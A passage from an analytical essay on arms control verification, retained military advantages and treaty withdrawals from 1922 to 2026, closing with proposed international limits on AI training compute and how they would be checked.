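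The American treaty outline of April 1962, reproduced in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), proposed cuts of this kind. Each major category of arms would fall by 30 percent in the first three years and by half of what remained in the next three. The final stage would remove the rest, except arms for keeping order at home.

American military leaders opposed starting the cuts with nuclear weapons alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) complained to the Secretary of Defense that this would seriously reduce "the major military advantage we now enjoy". They wanted the Soviet Union to prove its good faith in the first phase before the United States went further, much as Acheson had in 1946. *Memorandum from McCloy to President Kennedy* (1961) reports that the Defense Department had already asked for missiles and bombers to be cut together with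 troops and conventional arms. The order of cuts thus mattered for the same reason as in 1946, when the American bomb was supposed to offset a larger Soviet army.

Balanced cuts could also leave two states with equal numbers of weapons but unequal breakout times, because one could rebuild much faster. In *Letter from McCone to Foster*, CIA director John McCone warned the head of the disarmament agency about arms factories that stayed intact. He thought a "controlled society" could keep them idle or nearly so, store components, train the workers from time to time, and return to full production very quickly.

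### Inspecting the arms a state keeps

The Soviet Union would not accept one sentence in the American draft of the principles. The United States wanted inspectors to confirm both that a state had destroyed the arms it promised to destroy and that the arms it kept did not exceed the agreed level. The Soviet government said that inspecting the retained arms would be espionage.

The Americans could not rely on counting what was destroyed, because that would not show how much was left. Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles when it has 1,200, and destroys 300 in front of inspectors. The inspectors can certify that 300 were destroyed, but they cannot tell that the state has 900 left instead of 700. The hidden 200 are a modest advantage at this stage. If they are still hidden when everyone is supposed to have none, they could decide a war, and their breakout time is zero because they are already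 built.

The Soviet objection was just as serious. To confirm that 700 missiles remained, inspectors would have to locate them and also search places that were supposed to have none. A country with fewer missiles would therefore be revealing targets to a stronger rival.

In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean recommended dropping the sentence so that the rest could go ahead. They feared that refusing to do so would look like a pretext, since the Soviet Union had accepted everything else in the American draft. The United States would preserve its position by restating it in a letter to Zorin, in a memorandum filed with the UN, and in its own disarmament plan. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, thought he could accept this because the statement was not a disarmament agreement.

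The compromise postponed the dispute. The American outline of 1962 again called for assurance about retained arms, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff held that disarmament without such assurance would endanger the United States. In March 1962, Gromyko said that the Soviet Union would accept any Western proposals on control over disarmament if the West accepted the Soviet disarmament program, according to a footnote in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* (1962). The offer may have conceded less than it seemed to, because the Soviet government distinguished control over disarmament from control over the arms that remained.

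### Small reciprocal steps

The two sides can reduce exposure by exchanging disclosure and access in small portions. In the schedule, suppose each disclosure by the leader shortens the follower's breakout time by two months, and each grant of access by the follower shortens the leader's detection time by two months. The exchange then takes six rounds. The leader could even go first in every round, because its margin would fall from three months to one with each disclosure and return to three with each grant of access. The follower would never have to open more than a sixth of what it had promised before receiving something in return.

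Small steps also let the parties start without settling everything. In his foreword to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*, Jerome Wiesner urged nations to try carefully studied measures without insisting on "a blueprint to completion". Harold Stassen had offered Zorin such a partial agreement in 1957, as a safeguarded first step, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*.

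The method works only if both sides can divide their contributions. The leader cannot hand over a finished plant in portions, and the follower has the same difficulty if one site contains most of its secrets.

Reciprocity can also turn a single breach into a collapse. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. It also gives the example of Germany and Britain, which at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, and the restraint ended. Wartime restraint is probably more fragile than a peacetime inspection schedule, but parties to a schedule would also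 need a way to deal with accidents before suspending the next step.

### Inspection that grows with disarmament

The American outline of 1962 tied the extent of inspection to the amount of disarmament under way and to the risk that a violation would pose. There is a good argument for this. While states still have large forces, a small hidden stock matters little, so light inspection is enough. When forces are near zero, the same stock could be decisive, but by then states have fewer military secrets to protect.

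The danger comes midway through disarmament. Suppose the follower starts with 400 missiles spread evenly over its territory, and the share of territory open to inspectors always equals the share of missiles destroyed.

| End of | Leader's missiles | Follower's missiles | Follower's missiles in closed areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stage yet | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| First stage | 700 | 280 | 196 |
| Second stage | 350 | 140 | 49 |
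| Third stage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the second stage, a leader with 350 missiles would face only 49 missiles whose general location it did not know. The follower's hidden force would have shrunk by almost nine tenths, but its total force by less than two thirds. A follower that relies on concealment to deter an attack might therefore stop after the first stage. This would be less of a problem if the follower had missiles that could survive an attack without being hidden.

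### Inspection by randomly chosen zones

Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard, proposed dividing each country into zones. The state would declare what it had in each zone, and inspectors would then enter zones chosen at random. A false declaration would be risky because the state would not know which zone was next. The American outline included a zonal system as one possibility, with states drawing up their own zones and inspectors covering all of them by the end of the third stage.

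If a state has ten zones and inspectors enter three at random, they have a 30 percent chance of finding a violation confined to one zone. The chance rises to 53 percent if the violation is spread over two zones and 92 percent if it is spread over five. Random inspections are therefore much more likely to detect a large program, with its mines, plants and laboratories, than a few hidden bombs. In the two-party bargaining model, a follower facing a large retained advantage is deterred from cheating only if its chance of being caught is at least 44 percent. Inspectors would have to enter five zones to deter a violation confined to one zone, but only three to deter one spread over two.

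This deters cheating but does not guarantee a warning. If inspectors have entered three of ten zones, and detection takes 6 months in an open zone and 18 in a closed one, a follower with a breakout time of 12 months that hides everything in one zone still has a 70 percent chance of success. The average detection time, 14.4 months, describes neither case.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no evidence that the zonal system as designed in 1962 would meet American security needs. They thought it might work if a well-trained team could enter any zone quickly and without obstruction. Speed matters because a state could otherwise move hidden weapons out of the chosen zone before the inspectors arrived.

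Zones limit how much the inspected state reveals at any one time, but the draw might choose its most sensitive zone first. A government like Saddam's, which feared for the ruler's life, would still worry about a 10 percent chance that the first zone contained his palaces.

### Custody by a third party

Under the American outline, in the first part of each year states would put the weapons due for elimination that year in depots supervised by the new International Disarmament Organization. In the second part, they would destroy or convert them. Before permanently losing its own weapons, each side could see that the other had made its deposit.

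Custody shortens detection time to almost nothing, since a state would have to expel the supervisors to get its weapons back. But it may not lengthen breakout time much. If a depot is on the owner's territory and the weapons still work, the owner could recover them within days, long before a rival that needs three months to respond could act. Storing essential parts separately or in another country would lengthen it, though the leader might then consider the weapons effectively lost.

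A third party could also inspect. Coe and Vaynman suggest that it might have full access but report only whether a state was complying, which in principle would remove the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust it. The Joint Chiefs doubted that an international body would be effective, citing control commissions in Korea, Vietnam and Laos, and wanted inspectors "fully loyal" to the side that asked for the inspection. Iraq, by contrast, feared with good reason that international inspectors were working for its enemy. The sensor proposed for the missile plant partly avoided this problem because both sides could examine what it was able to measure. Inspecting the chips used to train AI would also require a way to check one fact without revealing others, and Shih, Song and colleagues consider several approaches in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

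### Which orders need a retained advantage

The leader's three-month response time assumes that it can respond without first rebuilding anything. If it has disposed of its weapons and needs another six months to replace them, its response will take nine months.

| State of the agreement | Leader with weapons in reserve | Leader that must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| No access, no disclosure | Safe (21 against 24) | Exposed (27 against 24) |
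| Disclosure without access | Exposed (21 against 12) | Exposed (27 against 12) |
| Access without disclosure | Safe (9 against 24) | Safe (15 against 24) |
| Access and partial disclosure | Safe (9 against 16) | Safe (15 against 16) |
| Access and full disclosure | Safe (9 against 12) | Exposed (15 against 12) |

A leader that disarms before it can inspect the follower needs a reserve of weapons. If it discloses its knowledge first, even a reserve will not give it enough warning, though a large one would make the follower's first weapon less dangerous. Leaders will therefore ask for the largest advantage when the order of steps postpones inspection, as it did in Gromyko's 1946 proposal.

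If access comes first, the leader can give up its finished weapons as long as it withholds enough knowledge to keep the follower's breakout time above 15 months. The leader still has an advantage, but a less threatening one. The follower also gains, because once the leader needs six months to rebuild, a follower that can respond in three months is safe if its inspectors would detect the rebuilding in less than three months.

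To disclose everything and keep no reserve, the leader would have to be able to detect a violation in under three months, rather than the six that inspectors need in this schedule. Better inspection can replace a retained advantage, but only as far as the follower can safely allow. The parties can also use detection time to limit the advantage. A leader that wants a reserve purely for safety should be able to name the detection time at which it would give the reserve up, and the follower could then decide whether the extra inspection was worth accepting.

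## Later treaties that prepared for their own failure

Since 1946, governments have often signed arms control agreements while preparing for them to fail, mostly by keeping laboratories, warheads or machinery that the agreements did not restrict. Some of these agreements have lasted and others have ended, so we can compare what each side kept and whether the other could match it.

### The Washington Treaty as a contrast

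While it was in force, the Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, but Japan only 315,000. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the smaller figure partly because he thought Japan could not win a shipbuilding race against the United States. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen bases near Japan, such as those in the Philippines and Hong Kong.

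The treaty did not reserve an advantage for either side in case it collapsed, but the United States had one anyway because its far larger industry meant it could build faster than Japan once the limits ended.

Article XXIII of the Washington Naval Treaty kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it for all five, on or after that date, by giving two years' notice. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys exit clauses and notes that the party did not have to give a reason. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

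Japan left the agreement even though its rival had the stronger fallback position. Many Japanese naval officers had come to see the ratio as intolerable, so the prospect of losing a naval arms race no longer kept Japan in. A retained advantage deters a follower from leaving only if the follower still values the agreement.

### The safeguards of 1963

In 1961 the United States learned the value of keeping the ability to test in reserve. Both it and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out dozens of atmospheric tests in about two months. The United States began testing underground within two weeks of the Soviet resumption but did not start its own atmospheric series until the following April.

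When the two countries negotiated a test ban in Moscow in July 1963, they left out underground tests. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet government, and the negotiators finished in 12 days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on such inspections for a complete ban, but the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* records that they dropped this requirement if the ban allowed underground tests.

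The Chiefs then had to decide whether to support the treaty. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, written in 1963, they set four conditions:

- the Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant advantage in an important area of weapons technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty
- successful cheating must not seriously affect the military balance
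- the United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay
- if the treaty did not fully meet the first two conditions, it must bring adequate advantages elsewhere

The Chiefs found that the treaty did not fully meet their first condition. The Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs, and the treaty would preserve that lead because the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests. The United States was probably ahead in small battlefield weapons, but the treaty would let the Soviet Union catch up by testing underground. The Chiefs accepted this because the United States was clearly ahead in overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war, and because they hoped the treaty would divide the Soviet Union from China.

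The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried less about secret Soviet tests under the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty than about an abrupt Soviet exit followed by a full series of atmospheric tests, like the one in 1961. They made their support for the treaty conditional on four "safeguards": the United States would test vigorously underground, maintain modern weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations.

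The third safeguard was a reserve, and the first two kept it useful by giving weapons scientists work. None of the safeguards needed Soviet consent, because the treaty did not prohibit them. The Soviet Union could do the same, and it continued testing underground.

President Kennedy therefore negotiated over the safeguards with the Senate instead of with Moscow. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a Congressional Research Service report (Medalia 2009), describes how the Senate leaders of both parties asked him for assurances. He gave them in a letter of 10 September 1963, which won over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen. Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

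The safeguards also reduced what the treaty achieved. In 1971 a Pentagon official said underground testing had made possible the existing designs of two new American missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

The reserve for atmospheric tests did not last because it was expensive, underground testing had worked better than expected, and the public would probably have objected to new fallout. In 1976 President Ford reduced the goal from prompt resumption to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress prohibited spending on even that. The treaty is still in force. Readiness to resume testing seems to have mattered more for getting the treaty through the Senate than for keeping the Soviet Union in it, although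 the Soviet Union had less reason to leave once it too could learn what it needed underground.

### Safeguards for a complete test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, so underground testing could no longer serve as a safeguard. President Clinton replaced it with a program to maintain warheads through computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to Medalia, Congress gave the program $68.9 billion between fiscal years 1996 and 2008. Clinton also promised to maintain the laboratories and the basic ability to resume testing, and to improve monitoring and intelligence.

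His sixth safeguard concerned withdrawal. Each year, the secretaries of defense and energy would report whether they could certify the American stockpile as safe and reliable. If they could not, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. In 1999 Senate Democrats rewrote this as a binding condition that would require any future president who decided that tests were necessary to withdraw. Other countries would thus have known one event that would make the United States leave, but only American officials would have decided whether it had happened.

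The Senate accepted the six safeguards unanimously and then rejected the treaty, 48 in favor and 51 against. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said he had no problem with the safeguards, but he and his allies doubted that any safeguard could replace testing. A retained advantage can therefore fail to win over the leader's own legislature, whether or not the follower accepts it.

Medalia describes the bargaining problem in a future Senate vote. The treaty needs 67 votes, and the last few senators can demand new warhead plants or other expensive measures in return for theirs. At some point the package becomes so large that the treaty's supporters no longer think the treaty is worth it. The package might also alarm other countries, since a government that modernizes its warhead plants while signing a test ban appears to plan on keeping its nuclear weapons.

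India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, objecting that it let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons without test explosions. The treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 specific states, of which eight have not ratified it and one, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification.

The United States also has an advantage that depends on the ban lasting. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026), a hearing transcript, Senator Jack Reed said the United States had conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, Russia 715 and China 45. He argued that new American tests would encourage rivals to close the knowledge gap. China could learn much more from its next ten tests than the United States could from another ten. If the informal moratorium on testing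 collapsed, the United States might therefore lose some of its lead even if it could resume testing quickly.

### Stored warheads and the end of New START

Many nuclear missiles can carry several warheads. Under strategic arms treaties, the United States and Russia met some of their limits by removing warheads from missiles and storing them. Putting them back is called uploading. START, signed in 1991, let each side exclude up to 1,250 removed warheads from its count. At Helsinki in 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a further treaty should include the destruction of warheads, partly to prevent a rapid increase in deployed numbers, but their governments never concluded it.

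New START, which entered into force in 2011, had no such cap. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but it did not limit stored warheads. A third limit, of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers, restricted how many spares a party could keep for a quick expansion.

President Putin suspended Russian participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data. The treaty did not permit this, as the former American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller told the Senate, but she added that Russia had stayed within the limits (Gottemoeller, 2026). The State Department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

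In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. The United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The next day, an American official reminded other governments that the United States retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity" and could use it if the president decided to.

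In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, analysts estimated how many warheads each side could add:

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800, with hundreds ready in days or weeks | Hundreds, relatively quickly |
| Submarines | 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400, some of them only after several years | About 400 |

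Counting only missiles, the United States could add 800 to 900 warheads and Russia 600 to 700. The American total assumes a realistic load for submarine missiles, below their full capacity. Filling every submarine missile would add 800 to 900 warheads by itself, but would leave commanders with fewer options for a limited strike.

The United States thus appears to have the larger reserve, but several American experts expected Russia to expand faster. Gottemoeller had served on a bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy, and she cited its 2023 finding that Russia's new missiles had a lot of room for extra warheads and its weapons plants had spare capacity. The Senate committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, said that Russia could produce far more nuclear weapons than the United States. Some American missiles would need new parts before they could carry more than one warhead, according to The War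 Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean for America's Stockpile*.

Both claims can be true, because one concerns the size of the reserve and the other the speed of using it. As an invented example, suppose both countries start with the same number of warheads. The United States then adds 300 a year for three years, while Russia adds 600 in the first year and none after that. Russia would be ahead by 300 after one year and behind by 300 after three. If Russian factories could also add 200 new warheads in each later year, Russia would still be ahead after three years. An estimate of a country's fallback position should therefore give a date as well as a number of warheads.

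Uncertainty about how quickly warheads could be uploaded led American experts to opposite recommendations. Gottemoeller supported the one-year extension because it would keep Russia from uploading while the United States prepared for a larger Chinese arsenal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits*, some opponents objected that it would prevent the United States from starting to upload, which might take several years. If preparation is legal under the limits, as Gottemoeller argued, waiting to upload does less harm than these opponents suggested. The 2023 commission had unanimously advised preparing to upload the reserve, as another member, Billingslea (2025), reminded the Senate.

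After New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. Within days, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on Washington's readiness to use its reserve, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). This account is partisan, but it illustrates how a reserve meant as insurance can look to the other side like a plan to leave. In August, the newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were holding no arms control talks.

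In November Putin, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Sputnik), but a statement of that kind does not limit warheads.

For most of the time New START was in force, neither side would have gained a clear advantage if it collapsed. Both had reserves, and both stayed at or near the limits, even after they stopped exchanging data in 2023. The reserves may have helped by making a small violation pointless. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that both governments had planned their new missiles and submarines around the treaty's limits, which gave them a simpler reason to comply.

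### The Iran agreement of 2015

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran and the governments negotiating with it kept different kinds of reserves. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agreement allowed it to enrich with no more than 5,060 of them for the first ten years, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for fifteen. Iran stored most of the rest at its Natanz site under international monitoring. It also removed the core of a reactor at Arak and filled the core with concrete, which was much harder to reverse than storing centrifuges.

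American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Building the weapon would have taken additional time. Because inspections were frequent, the other governments expected to have most of that year to respond.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the United States and its partners could restore sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. Security Council Resolution 2231 allowed any participant to report significant noncompliance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that was party to the deal could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions by itself, though it could not lift them again alone. This solved a version of Baruch's problem, because Iran's allies on the Council could not veto the return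 of sanctions.

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had been reporting that Iran was within the limits. He objected that many of the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles, and he expected renewed American sanctions to produce a better one. In terms of the two-party model, he thought the American fallback position was worth more than the agreement. The United States could act on that belief because it could restore its own sanctions without anyone's consent, and because most large foreign companies would rather lose Iran's market than America's.

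Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in steps. It began using more advanced centrifuges, and in early 2023 a Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days. This left Iran closer to a bomb than it had been before the agreement. The United States could still apply economic pressure after the agreement collapsed, but it no longer had a year's warning of a breakout.

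In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Nearly all the other members of the Security Council refused to recognize the attempt because the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement. In practice, then, a state's right to restore the sanctions depended on its own conduct. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, triggered the same procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as unlawful.

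The European governments had little time left, because the right would have expired on 18 October. An expiry date can reassure the weaker party that the threat will end, but it also gives the holder of the right a reason to act before then. The deadline was one of several reasons to act in this case. Iran had accumulated uranium far beyond the limits, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June.

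After further American and Israeli attacks in 2026, Iranian politicians began openly discussing whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well. On 1 November the foreign minister said that Iran remained a member and upheld its commitments (Khatiri 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). Later that month the head of a parliamentary committee said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law very quickly if the leadership decided on it (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*).

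### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

If Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would use the treaty's withdrawal clause, whose wording goes back to the 1963 test ban. A party that withdraws must cite "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and New START have similar clauses. The withdrawing state decides for itself whether the events are extraordinary enough, but some of the treaties require it to explain what they were.

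The notice periods for withdrawal are short. New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require three months, although Finke gives six for the latter, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six. Finke reports that a four-month period falls at only the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements, so most require longer notice. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons requires twelve months, and a member at war stays bound until the war ends, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

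The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty had severely limited defenses against long-range missiles so that neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation. President George W. Bush argued that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Neither danger involved a Russian violation. The United States left lawfully six months later and began building an interceptor site in Alaska within days.

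Russia had the same right to leave and build defenses, but much less money to do so. Instead, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, it declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty that had never entered into force but would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. By leaving one treaty, the leader thus lost a prospective restriction on the follower under another.

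North Korea used the equivalent clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty twice. It gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium program and stored about 8,000 used fuel rods under international monitoring. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs and stayed in North Korea.

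That agreement collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The United States and many other members do not accept the withdrawal as valid. North Korea extracted the plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

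The American consultants of 1946 had also relied on location when they kept the atomic plants on American soil. In North Korea's case, location helped the weaker party. The United States remained far stronger, but storing the rods at home gave North Korea a much shorter breakout time than shipping them abroad would have. The notice period made little difference to either side once the inspectors had gone.

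The United States also used such a clause in 2019, when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it. The clause allows withdrawal with or without a violation, so a follower cannot rely on its wording to stop the leader from leaving when no one has cheated.

### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | What a party kept | Could the other side match it? | Outcome |
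|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The United States kept a larger shipbuilding industry | No | Ended in 1936 after Japan's notice |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | The United States kept laboratories, underground tests and readiness for atmospheric tests | Yes | Still in force; the United States gave up the readiness in 1993 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Both sides kept research programs and a few permitted defenses | At first, but Russia had less money by 2001 | The United States left in 2002 |
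| Agreement with North Korea, 1994 | North Korea kept used fuel on its territory | The United States already had far greater forces | Collapsed in 2002 |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | The United States kept laboratories, test readiness and the most test data | Partly | Never entered into force |
| New START, 2010 | Both sides kept stored warheads | Yes, at uncertain speed | Expired in 2026 |
| Iran agreement, 2015 | Iran kept centrifuges; the others kept the right to restore sanctions | No, since the reserves differed in kind | The United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

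Agreements in which both sides could match each other's reserves did better. The limited test ban has lasted more than 60 years, and New START ran its full term. This fits the model's result that two parties can accept a mild advantage more easily than a large one. But a state that can match an American reserve is usually a great power with its own nuclear deterrent, and may keep an agreement for that reason alone.

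The stakes were also lower in 1963, when the Joint Chiefs thought secret Soviet tests would be a relatively minor factor in the military balance. The test ban therefore shows that an agreement can last a long time alongside a reserve when cheating brings little gain. It is much weaker evidence about an agreement to give up a technology that might decide a war.

The United States had a strong fallback position before its exits of 2002 and 2018, as the model would predict. Japan, however, was in the weaker position when it left the Washington Treaty. There are too few exits, two of them by the same country, to estimate how much a retained advantage raises the chance that a party will leave.

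The table also omits the agreements that followers refused to sign. Suppose leaders propose ten agreements with a large retained advantage, followers reject eight, and the other two last. Someone who looked only at signed treaties could conclude that such terms always work. The failed negotiations of 1946 are useful partly because they left a detailed record of a refusal. Most proposals that a government drops because it expects a refusal leave no public record.

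## What proposed limits on AI training restrict and how they would be checked

Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count, such as battleships, warheads or centrifuges. Several proposals for AI would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model performs well. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable.

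### Why the proposals count operations

One detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing the model afterwards would be risky because, if it turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to control everyone who ran it, which takes more intrusive monitoring than controlling training.

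Compute is also easier to control than other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms, which can be emailed abroad. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on them.

The number of operations is still only a rough measure of danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that proving a developer stayed below a limit on operations does not prove that the limit was low enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous development because it is unclear how to classify development directly as dangerous or safe.

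### The limits in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, nobody would build a superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council in which each had a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits.

The table shows the three limits on training and how quickly two clusters of H100 chips would reach them if each chip ran at half its top speed with low-precision numbers. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

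| Limit | What the draft requires | Time for 16 H100s | Time for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model above this | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training above this | 2 years | Just under 3 hours |

A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. The Technical Body could also exempt work on things such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

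The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released the weights of many for anyone to download. Governments could not recall the downloaded copies, but they could stop people from modifying them heavily.

The draft applies these limits to each training run separately, so a developer could avoid them by splitting training into several runs. With 16 H100s, a developer could train an existing model for just under a week, stop short of 10²² FLOP and then start another run on the same model. After eleven such runs, the total would exceed 10²³ FLOP, although no single run would have needed approval. Negotiators could prevent this by counting all of a model's training toward the limits.

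The draft treats any unauthorized training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended. The 1946 plan would similarly have treated an unlicensed uranium mine as a danger signal.

### How far the limit is below the frontier

Scher and colleagues describe 10²⁴ FLOP as slightly less than the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. Their examples include the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

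The largest projects were much further above the limit. Baker and colleagues reported that by early 2025 frontier development was close to using hundreds of thousands of chips. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform almost 8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 800 times what the MIRI draft allows. Under the draft, new general-purpose models would therefore have to come from far smaller projects than the ones leading companies were already running in 2025.

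Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for a limit below existing levels, since its members had to scrap dozens of large warships. The AI limit would be less harsh in one respect, because companies could keep running the models they already had and would mostly be giving up future ones.

### Restrictions on chips and research

To enforce the limits, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Governments would register the location, type and number of the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. The Technical Body would also track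 new chips from the factory onward, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

AI could keep improving under a limit on compute, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on methods for spreading training over many sites to avoid monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid this one.

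Enforcing these restrictions would require monitoring people as well as machines. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and be stationed in organizations that had previously done AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. A government could plausibly keep track of the smaller group, and a large secret project would need to recruit from it. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI, which would be much harder to detect.

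The American precedent for keeping science secret is also legally uncertain. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government sued a publication that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

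### Introducing the agreement in stages

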